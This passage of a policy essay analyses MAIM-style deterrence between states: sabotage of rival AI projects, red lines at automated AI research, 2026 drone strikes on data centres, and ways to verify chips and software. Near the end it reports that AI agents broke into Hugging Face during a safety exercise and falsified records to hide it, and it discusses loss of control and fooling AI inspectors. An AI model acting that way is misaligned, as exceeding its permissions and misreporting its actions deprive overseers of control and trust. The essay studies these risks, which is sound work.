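Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubted that even a credible threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. The state might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

A simple model shows when they are right. Let *G* be the gain from completing the project, *S* the cost of stopping voluntarily, *M* the cost of suffering successful sabotage, and *d* the probability that the sabotage succeeds. Continuing is worth (1 − *d*)*G* − *dM*, and stopping is worth −*S*. The state does better by stopping only if:

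*d* > (*G* + *S*) / (*G* + *M*)

If stopping is as bad for the state as being sabotaged, the right-hand side equals 1, and only sabotage that is certain to succeed deters the state. Sabotage that might fail can deter only if being sabotaged is worse than stopping. The table shows how reliable sabotage must be when the gain is 10.

| | Sabotage costs 1 | Sabotage costs 3 | Sabotage costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
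| Stopping costs 1 | 100% | 85% | 55% |
| Stopping costs 0.2 | 93% | 78% | 51% |

The second row represents a state that gives up only recursion and keeps the rest of its AI industry, which helps deterrence a little. Threatening the state with greater harm helps much more, but the attacker must then threaten things other than the project.

Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting the development of superintelligence, draws the same conclusion in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation even if the action succeeds. MAIM begins as denial. If denial is too unreliable, states will have to add punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

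Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to continue. The threat would encourage that state to choose less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. If it still refused to negotiate, its rivals would have better evidence of its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a project and learn about it, but a government that continues anyway has not been deterred. Hendrycks and Khoja add that in practice no state would continue at any cost if it expected such a response.

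The fear of losing control is a better answer to the objection. Suppose a government thinks that completing a recursion is as likely to end in a disaster, valued at −10, as in a victory, valued at +10. The expected gain is then zero. If stopping is valued at −0.2 and being sabotaged at −1, stopping is the better choice as long as sabotage has more than a 20 percent chance of success. MAIM therefore works best on governments that already consider recursion dangerous to themselves, and least well on those that feel confident or expect a rival to go ahead if they stop.

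### What a delay would achieve

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Developers watch their training runs closely and can restart from a saved copy. They can switch off machines before a hostile program spreads to all of them, and different operators use different hardware. In tabletop exercises he took part in, players representing the United States and China tried to sabotage each other's projects. Both projects slowed but continued. He had not seen an exercise in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development, though he notes that the sample was small.

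Hendrycks and Khoja say that rivals could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. A delay of that length might be enough to prevent one state from dominating. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States in AI. If sabotage delayed the American projects by six months without delaying the Chinese ones, the lead would disappear. The saboteur could repeat the attack whenever the leader began to pull away.

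A delay does much less to prevent loss of control. Postponing an uncontrollable system from 2029 to 2030 helps only if people use the year to make it safer or to agree not to build it. Sabotage that lets the saboteur catch up might even leave two dangerous projects instead of one.

### Is recursion a usable red line?

Abecassis argues that if a recursion takes only days or weeks to produce superintelligence, a rival may not notice in time to stop it, let alone decide how. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years. If a recursion did prove too fast, governments could agree on earlier red lines.

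The reply succeeds if the recursion takes a year and rivals have good intelligence. It is less convincing if the recursion takes two or three months, because rivals can't respond until they detect it. A project moving at ten times the normal speed makes ten months of progress for each month it stays hidden. Once rivals detect it, they still have to decide whether the evidence justifies an attack, and the gradual escalation that makes MAIM safer gives the project more time to finish.

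Moving the red line earlier would give more warning, but it might also forbid a great deal of ordinary development, so stopping would mean giving up more. AI systems tend to improve at many tasks together, so a model trained to be a better programmer will usually be better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict these abilities beforehand, and users can extend them after training.

Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify an attack, none of which resembles a missile launch. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. They point out that American generals have said they might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tried to find out exactly how severe. Courts also enforce laws that require people to behave "reasonably". Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI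 Deterrence*, gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia does not know exactly what would get one shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would.

These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but they involve acts that become obvious when they go far enough. Everyone would notice if a cyberattack shut down the power grid or a fighter flew over Warsaw. A recursion, however, might begin in a company's existing data centre, using its existing models, and look to outsiders like ordinary heavy use.

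Anthropic's figures for 2026 show how gradual the change can be. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said its Claude models had "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. This isn't a recursion by Hendrycks and Khoja's definition, which covers only fully autonomous research.

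The work still left to people limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 26 percent of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. That would not sustain an acceleration if each new generation of models took 1.5 times as much work as the last. Research would go twice as fast if AI did 50 percent of it, ten times as fast at 90 percent, and a hundred times as fast at 99 percent.

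Most of the acceleration therefore comes near the end. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's choice of full autonomy as the dangerous point, since a company at 26 percent is still far from it. But a foreign spy would find it hard to tell 90 percent from 99 percent, even though the second project could be ten times faster. Anthropic would already have crossed a red line set at a quarter of AI research, and there are no reports that any government responded with sabotage. The red line still makes sense as a description of the danger, but it is already an unclear signal for when to attack.

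### Would the winner really dominate?

MAIM assumes that a state with superintelligence would be far more powerful than everyone else. Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons to doubt this. Progress may remain gradual, with the second-place country only months behind. Rivals may steal the leader's models by copying the files. And nuclear powers may keep their ability to retaliate even if they fall behind in AI.

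Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, and that states cannot base their security on the hope that it won't. A defender of MAIM commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that stealing a rival's model can itself count as sabotage, because it narrows the gap. But a country with far fewer chips might steal the leader's best model and still be unable to run enough copies of it to keep up.

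Mazarr doubts that a sudden leap will happen. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields. Scientists will still have to test discoveries, and factories will still have to make new weapons. If he is right, there will be no single moment when one country gains control of the others.

This objection damages MAIM less than it first appears to. If no decisive lead is possible and governments know it, they have little reason to sabotage one another to prevent one, and MAIM becomes mostly unnecessary. The danger is that governments may wrongly expect a rival to gain a decisive lead and attack a project that would never have threatened them. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply shows why a cautious government would worry about a recursion, but that worry is weak grounds for risking a war. The difficulty of disarming a nuclear power also counts against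 their argument.

### Could sabotage start a war?

A state that wants to sabotage a rival has to consider how the rival might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese cyberattack on American data centres might therefore risk nuclear war, and a missile strike certainly would. China's leaders might decide that American superintelligence was the smaller risk.

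Hendrycks and Khoja cite this policy to show that vague red lines work. If it protects the American power grid, it presumably protects data centres too. Their example therefore supports their view of deterrence in general but weakens MAIM, because the threat of retaliation deters the saboteur. A state could limit itself to sabotage too minor to provoke retaliation, but that may not be enough to stop the project.

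Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He and his RAND colleagues feared that the two sides would study each other's AI projects so anxiously that they would end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Jason Ross Arnold also worries about how little rivals can observe.

Poor information would make mistaken attacks common even if analysts were quite good. Suppose a government watches ten foreign projects, one of which is a recursion. Its analysts have a 90 percent chance of recognising the recursion and a 10 percent chance of mistaking each of the other projects for one. On average they would report 0.9 real recursions and 0.9 false ones, so half the attacks would hit harmless projects.

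Hendrycks and Khoja agree that mistakes and surprises could lead to war, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They say that without agreed rules, states would still attack one another's projects, but with less warning and more confusion. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

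The case for announcing a doctrine of sabotage is persuasive if states are going to consider sabotage anyway, because agreeing on the order of escalation beforehand should make war less likely. If states have no such plans, announcing the doctrine could create the fear it is supposed to control. Each side would start looking for ways into the other's data centres and would find evidence that the other was doing the same.

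Rehman and his colleagues also called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this better describes the bid for dominance, and that other states would be acting in self-defence. Even if they are right, the leading state is unlikely to see it that way, and its response will depend on its own view. Its government may believe it is building a defensive system, or just letting private companies do business.

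### Data centres under attack in 2026

Wildeford and Delaney wrote in their critique that governments regarded missile attacks on data centres as "beyond the pale". Then, on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attack shut down two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region. A Reuters story in Tuoi Tre News said it was the first time military action had disrupted a major American technology company's data centre. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that the sites supported enemy intelligence work. A month later, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) described another reported attack on Amazon's operations in Bahrain.

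In September, Amazon concluded that it could not recover data stored only at two of the damaged sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had already resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

In October, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. The strikes disrupted email, payments and navigation across Russia. They also hit the sites of Yandex's three supercomputers, whose American-designed chips Russia cannot easily replace. A few days later, Ukraine struck a data centre that Russia's largest bank was building.

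These attacks are good evidence for Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are vulnerable. The buildings are huge and cannot move, and drones are cheap. The planned Stargate campus in the UAE, which Iran has threatened, was originally supposed to cover ten square miles. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute expects frequent attacks on data centres in future wars, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*. Governments have tended to assign air defences to oil refineries and water plants before data centres.

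The attacks are weaker evidence of whether a government would strike first in peacetime, because Iran and Ukraine were already at war and a raid on a data centre added little to the risk of escalation. Iran hit American-owned buildings in the Gulf, not on American soil. Ukraine did strike inside Russia, a nuclear power, but Russia had been bombing Ukraine for years. Neither country was trying to stop a project close to superintelligence, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects the Ukrainian strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race.

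Amazon's customers recovered because they had copies elsewhere, which is what Abecassis would expect. A large training project is harder to move because it needs tens of thousands of advanced chips, which are much harder to replace than software is to copy. Suppose a developer spreads its chips evenly over ten sites and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each site. On average one site survives, and with a tenth of the chips, a six-month training run takes five years. The same success rate against ten missile submarines would leave an average of one submarine, which could still destroy many cities. Sabotage can therefore succeed with a far lower hit rate than a disarming nuclear strike would need.

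That advantage shrinks as the number of sites grows. An attack on ten data centres might be seen as a limited operation, but attacking 300 would require a bombing campaign across a whole country. That country's government would probably treat the campaign as the start of a full war.

### The trouble with hardening

A state can respond to the threat of sabotage by protecting its projects. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be too slow and expensive to do well. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that a very large project would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Cooling the machines and replacing old chips would be difficult, and spies and hackers could still get in. A rival could also attack during construction.

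That last possibility is more dangerous than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. A rival that learns a data centre will be safe from attack in two years has until then to stop the project, and may never have another chance. Construction meant to make a preventive attack pointless can therefore provoke one, for the same reason that an unfinished missile defence can.

Protection against hackers is quicker and cheaper than digging, and it may cause more trouble for MAIM. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects become secure against covert sabotage, missile attack may be the only option left, and a rival would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war. Delaney accepts this and suggests that a government that prefers MAIM to a race should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that foreign spies can see what its projects are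 doing and sabotage them without bombs.

Few governments would follow that advice. A weakness that Chinese intelligence can exploit may also be open to criminals and terrorists, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI away from both groups. No one knows how to leave a weakness that only a responsible rival can exploit. Companies also have commercial secrets to protect, so they will improve their security as AI makes hacking easier, regardless of how this affects the balance between states.

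In the nuclear balance, each side gained when the other's weapons became harder to destroy, so self-interest often favored stability. Under MAIM, each state wants to protect its own project, but stability requires states to resist that temptation and leave their projects open to sabotage for as long as MAIM lasts. Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that protection takes time and money that a racing state would rather spend on AI. That may be true of underground bunkers for some years, but probably not of computer security.

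### What governments appear to believe

Hendrycks and colleagues presented MAIM as both a prediction and a recommendation, which has confused the debate. Delaney separates the two. He says that for the prediction to come true, China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, China must then act to delay American AI by at least six months, and the United States must back down. The two countries are his example, and their roles could be reversed. He gives the three steps probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 percent, for a combined probability of about 25 percent.

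These are one researcher's guesses, and small changes to them would change the result a lot. Raising each by ten points would give about 39 percent, and lowering each by ten points would give 15 percent. Delaney thinks China would find it psychologically and institutionally hard to begin such attacks, though less so if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

Neither government seems to be thinking in these terms. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. According to most reports he has seen, Chinese experts expect a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model, rather than a sudden and decisive disadvantage. Delaney says influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that current kinds of AI will lead to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja assume Chinese analysts are as alert to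 the danger as American ones. That may be true of some, but a threat deters only if leaders on both sides take it seriously.

Two proposals from RAND would make AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's projects, while dispersing, concealing and defending their own data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States build an AI industry that could survive attacks and develop ways to counter rivals' new weapons. Both proposals follow the nuclear example more closely than MAIM does, because they aim to make a first strike useless.

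They share a weakness that MAIM does not have, because a data centre that can survive an attack also protects a recursion that other states have good reason to stop. This may not matter much if AI advances as gradually as Mazarr expects. But if a recursion gives one country a decisive lead or escapes its control, the other states will have helped to make it impossible to stop.

Abecassis would keep the threat of force but apply it earlier, before anyone has a system capable of recursion. He suggests drawing the red line at the manufacture of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power that frontier AI requires. This would give governments more time to respond, but they would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Chip factories and large data centres are also much easier to detect than a change in what a data centre's software is doing.

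## Can rivals verify what the others are building?

Deterrence depends on knowing what a rival has. A government cannot deter a programme it hasn't noticed, and it may attack a harmless one by mistake. Both errors happened in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a large secret programme to enrich uranium. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely because they believed it was hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding its nuclear programme. Search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

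### What makes nuclear forces countable

Nuclear weapons are easier to monitor than most weapons. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Enriching uranium takes a hall full of centrifuges, and making plutonium takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant. These plants need unusual equipment, and inspectors can test dust from their walls to learn what they have made.

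Missile silos are also hard to hide from satellites during construction. In the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but no such gap existed. American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960, and by September 1961 intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles.

The ABM Treaty relied on satellites too. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, also allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

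The American negotiator Paul Nitze considered nuclear verification good enough if it would reveal any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Inspectors could therefore miss some weapons, because 20 hidden missiles change very little when each side has thousands of warheads. A single hidden project could matter far more if it led to superintelligence or to factories that could quickly copy themselves, so meeting Nitze's standard for AI and nanotechnology would require much better monitoring.

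### Factories that could arm a country overnight

In an essay for IEET, Mike Treder contrasted nanotechnology with nuclear weapons, which require huge research and industrial programmes that other countries can track. Molecular manufacturing would make prototypes cheap, so a country could perfect a weapon quickly and then produce vast numbers overnight. Treder concluded that countries would find it nearly impossible to know how much war-making capacity a neighbour might soon have. He thought this uncertainty might make some governments more cautious but tempt others to strike early.

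Gubrud had been more hopeful in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He argued that states could verify a promise not to mass-produce weapons or prepare the facilities to do so, if they let treaty partners place monitoring equipment on their territory. He thought people who dismissed arms control as unverifiable underestimated what willing governments could do.

Much of the difference between Treder and Gubrud comes from the distinction between the weapons a country has and its capacity to build more. Inspectors can count existing weapons, but with fast factories, the number a country could build before anyone responds matters more. Nuclear negotiators have dealt with a slower version of this problem. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium so that the country would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, which left other governments time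 to react.

Suppose a country has 1,000 tonnes of general-purpose molecular factories, and each can make its own weight in products every day, as Treder imagined. Inspectors find no weapons. If the government then has the factories copy themselves, it will have about a million tonnes of them after ten days and can make a million tonnes of weapons on the eleventh. Inspectors who visit once a month would have slightly more than a one-in-three chance of arriving before the build-up was finished.

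Permanent sensors would do better, especially if they measured energy. If assembling a kilogram takes one megajoule, the last doubling of the factories would require nearly six gigawatts for a day, about the output of six large nuclear reactors. That much waste heat would be hard to hide. But three days earlier the factories would need only about 0.7 gigawatts, which a large industrial country might disguise as ordinary use. Energy monitoring might therefore give a few days' warning, less than the eight days between the first photographs of the missiles in Cuba and Kennedy's announcement of his response.

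A treaty could provide more warning by limiting the factories. If the country in this example had only one tonne of factories, it would need another ten days. But the same factories would make medicines, solar panels and houses, which few governments would want to give up. Gubrud doubted that states would go for long with far fewer weapons than they could cheaply make.

Monitoring should be easiest at the beginning, when inspectors could look for the vats, feedstocks and heavy energy use of early replicators. Gubrud expected more advanced machines to take their materials from their surroundings and build any facilities they needed. A monitoring system that worked well on the first generation could miss later ones.

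In his book *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), the German physicist Jürgen Altmann argued for preventive arms control, which limits a weapon before any country deploys it. His proposals included a ban, with few exceptions, on very small mobile robots. A complete ban is easier to check than a numerical limit because finding even one machine establishes a violation, whereas a limit of, say, 10,000 requires inspectors to count them.

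Gubrud thought early agreement would be politically difficult because support for arms control comes mainly from public fear of war, which is lowest when agreement would be easiest. He also expected a weak verification system to collapse in a serious crisis, when a government that felt threatened would expel the monitors. Their expulsion would be a warning, but with fast replicators it might come only days before the build-up was complete.

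### What outsiders can see of an AI project

AI projects pose a similar problem, because the same chips can run a model for customers one day and train a new one the next. Arnold (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that MAIM requires the United States and China to observe each other's progress far better than they are likely to manage.

Outsiders can photograph data centres, estimate their power use, follow shipments of chips, and track what prominent scientists are doing. But Arnold worries that progress also depends on better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data, none of which is visible by satellite. A government might notice China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud computing service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. It might also miss a small team with a much better algorithm.

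Arnold's main example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 needed much less money and equipment than leading American models, and it surprised senior officials in Washington as well as many AI developers. DeepSeek reported training the underlying model on 2,048 chips, few enough to fit inside an ordinary industrial building. The company had already published a long technical account of that model in December 2024. The officials and developers were therefore surprised partly because they had overlooked public evidence, which a secret military project would not provide.

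Better algorithms gradually weaken any rule based on chips. If they halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in three years. If a treaty exempted sites with 10,000 chips or fewer from monitoring, an exempt site could train the system after about three years and four months. A secret discovery that made training ten times more efficient would let it do so immediately.

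Chip counts would still be useful. Researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, and a country needs more of it to run many copies of a finished model. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate an intelligence recursion with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher working at once. A few thousand hidden chips might be enough for a breakthrough but too few to run that many copies quickly. Monitoring chips is therefore a better way to detect a large recursion than the discovery that makes one possible.

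The United States and China also differ in how easily they can monitor each other. China has more companies to watch (Arnold counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models), but their security is often poor, and an open society is easier to spy on. Chinese companies are probably harder to infiltrate, although many publish their models for anyone to download. If one government sees much less than the other, it has more reason to assume the worst, even when both are at the same stage of development.

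Arnold adds that better spying may not calm either side. An agent who can read a company's code to check for a recursion can also steal it. The company can't tell which the agent intends, so it tightens security and the rival learns less. To avoid sabotage, a government might also spread false evidence that its projects were behind schedule. A rival that discovered the deception would have less reason to believe honest reassurances later.

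### Checking chips, buildings and software

Rivals could use agreed checks to learn some of what they would otherwise have to learn by spying. The simplest check is to confirm where chips are. Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping records of chip sales and inventories, and updating the built-in software of advanced chips so that they can report their location.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make the signal travel faster. However, a thief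 who extracted the key could answer from another machine near the server.

Location checks are the closest of the proposed checks to practical use. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to estimate which country its chips were in. Such checks would help expose smuggling and undeclared clusters of chips, but they would miss older chips without the feature and chips from manufacturers outside the scheme, a growing gap as China develops its own. They also show where a chip is but not who is using it, and customers can rent computing power in overseas data centres remotely. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in those data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

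Inspecting data centres would reveal more, because inspectors could count the chips, measure the electricity and cooling, and compare the results with what the owner had declared. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such transparency to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly unarmed aircraft over their territory to show that they were not hiding military preparations. The United States left that treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

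An inspector can confirm that a data centre contains 50,000 chips without learning what the chips are being used for, and can't visit a site they don't know about. Inspectors already use the practical methods at nuclear plants, where they count equipment and install cameras and seals, but they lack permission to do the same at rivals' data centres. The United States and China have not announced any arrangement to inspect each other's.

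Inspectors would have to examine software to distinguish a recursion from ordinary use, and companies would fear that this would expose their secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could read the code and commands on site and report only whether the project was obeying the rules. Unlike a human inspector, the system would not retain what it had read.

An AI inspector might detect what satellites and chip counts cannot. But it would work only at sites where it had access, and it would have to confirm that the code it was reading was the code actually running. Both governments would also have to trust it. An American company would not want a Chinese model searching its files, and China would suspect an American one of passing on what it found. If the two governments built the inspector together, each would look for ways to fool it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea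 speculative and expect it to help mainly in the far future, when AI development needs fewer resources or is less centralised. Arnold objects that a dangerous project could be well advanced by then.

A less ambitious method would check samples of the work. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips keep occasional records of the models they are training, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's account. Suppose forbidden training takes up 1 percent of a data centre's work. If inspectors examined 300 records at random, they would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one from the forbidden training, however large the data centre was. They would still need to recognise it, and the records would have to be ones the owner could not alter. The method would also miss any training done on chips that keep no records.

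### When most alarms are false

Each of these checks would sometimes be wrong, and even an accurate one can produce mostly false alarms when forbidden projects are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 large AI projects are forbidden, and a monitor catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. It would catch 45 forbidden projects and flag 95 harmless ones, so about two in three alarms would be false.

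| Quality of monitoring | Forbidden projects caught (of 50) | Harmless projects flagged (of 950) | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 10% | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 40% | 30 | 380 | 93% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| Two independent checks like the first row, both needed | 41 | 10 | 19% |

The 95 mistakes would be an inconvenience if each alarm led to a telephone call or a visit, but sabotage would make them 95 attacks on innocent projects, any of which could provoke retaliation. With the monitor in the first row, sabotaging every flagged project would be worthwhile only if stopping a forbidden project did at least 2.1 times as much good as attacking a harmless one did harm. A government that believed its survival was at stake might easily decide that it did. Arnold describes how fear could grow as each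 side expects the other to attack on suspicion and considers attacking first.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a government that expects punishment anyway has less reason to obey. Let *d* be the chance of catching a forbidden project, *f* the chance of wrongly flagging a harmless one, *L* the loss from punishment and *G* the gain from cheating. A government that cheats gets *G* − *dL* on average, and one that obeys gets −*fL*. Obeying is better if:

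(*d* − *f*)*L* > *G*

Suppose a government would gain 8 by cheating. With the monitor in the first row, a punishment worse than 10 is enough to deter it, but with the monitor in the second row, the punishment has to be worse than 40. Poor monitoring therefore pushes governments towards harsher threats, which do more damage when the alarm is false.

A second check can spare many harmless projects from punishment without weakening deterrence. When both checks must agree, a forbidden project is caught 81 percent of the time and a harmless one is flagged 1 percent of the time. The gap between the two rates is still 80 points, so the same punishment deters just as well, but about 10 harmless projects are punished instead of 95. This requires the checks to make independent mistakes, and two agencies studying the same satellite photographs would often be wrong together. The second check also takes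 time, so agreed inspections that can begin within days have an advantage over a spying operation that takes months.

These figures hold only if the owners of forbidden projects don't disguise them in response to monitoring. But owners would try to make the projects look like ordinary work, so *d* would fall over time unless the monitors also improved.

### Who would enforce an agreement?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a voluntary treaty to stop dangerous AI development would be "toothless" without verification, because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work. They also think governments would break a treaty that had no threat of force behind it. In their view, the threat of sabotage comes first and gives rivals a reason to accept inspections, since a state that can prove its data centre is harmless is less likely to have it attacked.

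In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) make verified restraint the main aim. They want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to monitor, evaluate and restrict dangerous AI development. Governments could then impose a worldwide halt until researchers had good reason to think it was safe to continue, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher think a system based on threats of sabotage is more likely to lead to war, though they are interested in whether it could develop into a verified agreement.

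If rivals agreed to inspections, companies would not have to leave their projects open to foreign spies, because they could give inspectors access and still keep everyone else out. Inspections would not remove the need for a threat, because someone would have to stop any forbidden project the inspectors found.

Governments could threaten violators with penalties milder than missile strikes, such as cutting off their supply of chips, imposing trade sanctions or refusing to share the benefits of AI. Better monitoring makes these penalties more useful, because a mild penalty can deter a government that expects to be caught. But they may work too slowly. A government close to a decisive advantage might accept a year of sanctions if it expected to be too powerful for anyone to challenge by the end of it. Other countries need a way to stop the work itself in such a case.

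Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which would let several countries disable AI projects together instead of leaving each to sabotage the others. If either side could use the switch alone, it might shut down a large part of the other's economy over a false alarm or a trade dispute. If both had to agree, the violator would refuse. Giving the decision to a majority of several countries avoids both problems, but a powerful state might not accept being outvoted, and the switch would work only on the chips connected to it.

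A halt would also become harder to police the longer it lasted. If algorithms kept improving at the rate in the earlier example, work that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 after ten years. A halt would stop the largest experiments, which would slow this improvement but probably not end it. Governments would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips or restrict research on algorithms, which is much harder to observe.

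Verification does not guarantee that an agreement will last. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Accurate information about a rival's behaviour helps governments that want the agreement, but it does little to persuade a government that thinks the terms are bad.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that a superintelligence built in violation of an AI treaty could punish its creators. He accepts that a state might gain enormously by breaking the treaty and building one, so he wants countries and companies to declare publicly that anyone who does so should lose more than they gain. He hopes the resulting system would learn of the declaration and act on it. A well-behaved system might refuse to reward creators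 who broke the treaty. If the system were badly behaved, Manheim thinks its creators would be foolish to trust it.

This would require very little, and it addresses the period after a violator has succeeded, when no other state may be able to punish it. But a government planning to break a treaty would presumably also try to train the system to obey its orders and ignore the declaration. Its rivals would have no control over the result, whether or not that training worked. Manheim claims only that the norm might shift incentives a little, so states would still need to find a violator's project before it succeeds.

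### The US-China talks

In September 2026 the United States and China held the first round of a new AI dialogue, led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The White House announced the dialogue on 25 September, after a summit in Washington, and the Chinese government confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The two governments agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

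Each government decides what to report through the channel and the other has to take its word, so the channel doesn't provide verification, but it could still prevent a mistaken attack. In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying records. If runaway agents did the same to a Chinese hospital or power company, Beijing might take it for an American cyberattack. A prompt warning from Washington would offer another explanation, which Chinese investigators could check against their own findings.

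The analyst Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and Chinese governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on which incidents to pass on and probably hire technical staff to handle them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would run the channel or what would happen after an alert. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as relations between the two countries would allow.

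Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general, saying that Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control.

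A promise of this kind is very hard to verify. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A satellite can photograph a missile but not the person who is supposed to approve its launch. An army could also obey the wording while giving an officer only ten seconds to accept a computer's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make.

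Competition continued alongside the talks. The American restrictions on remote access to chips came out on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The two governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

Bessent said in a speech before the summit that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a modest but useful step for verification. Inspectors cannot look for a dangerous model until their governments agree on how to recognise one, and common tests could give them a definition without requiring either country to open its data centres.

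## Does deterrence still work with many armed actors?

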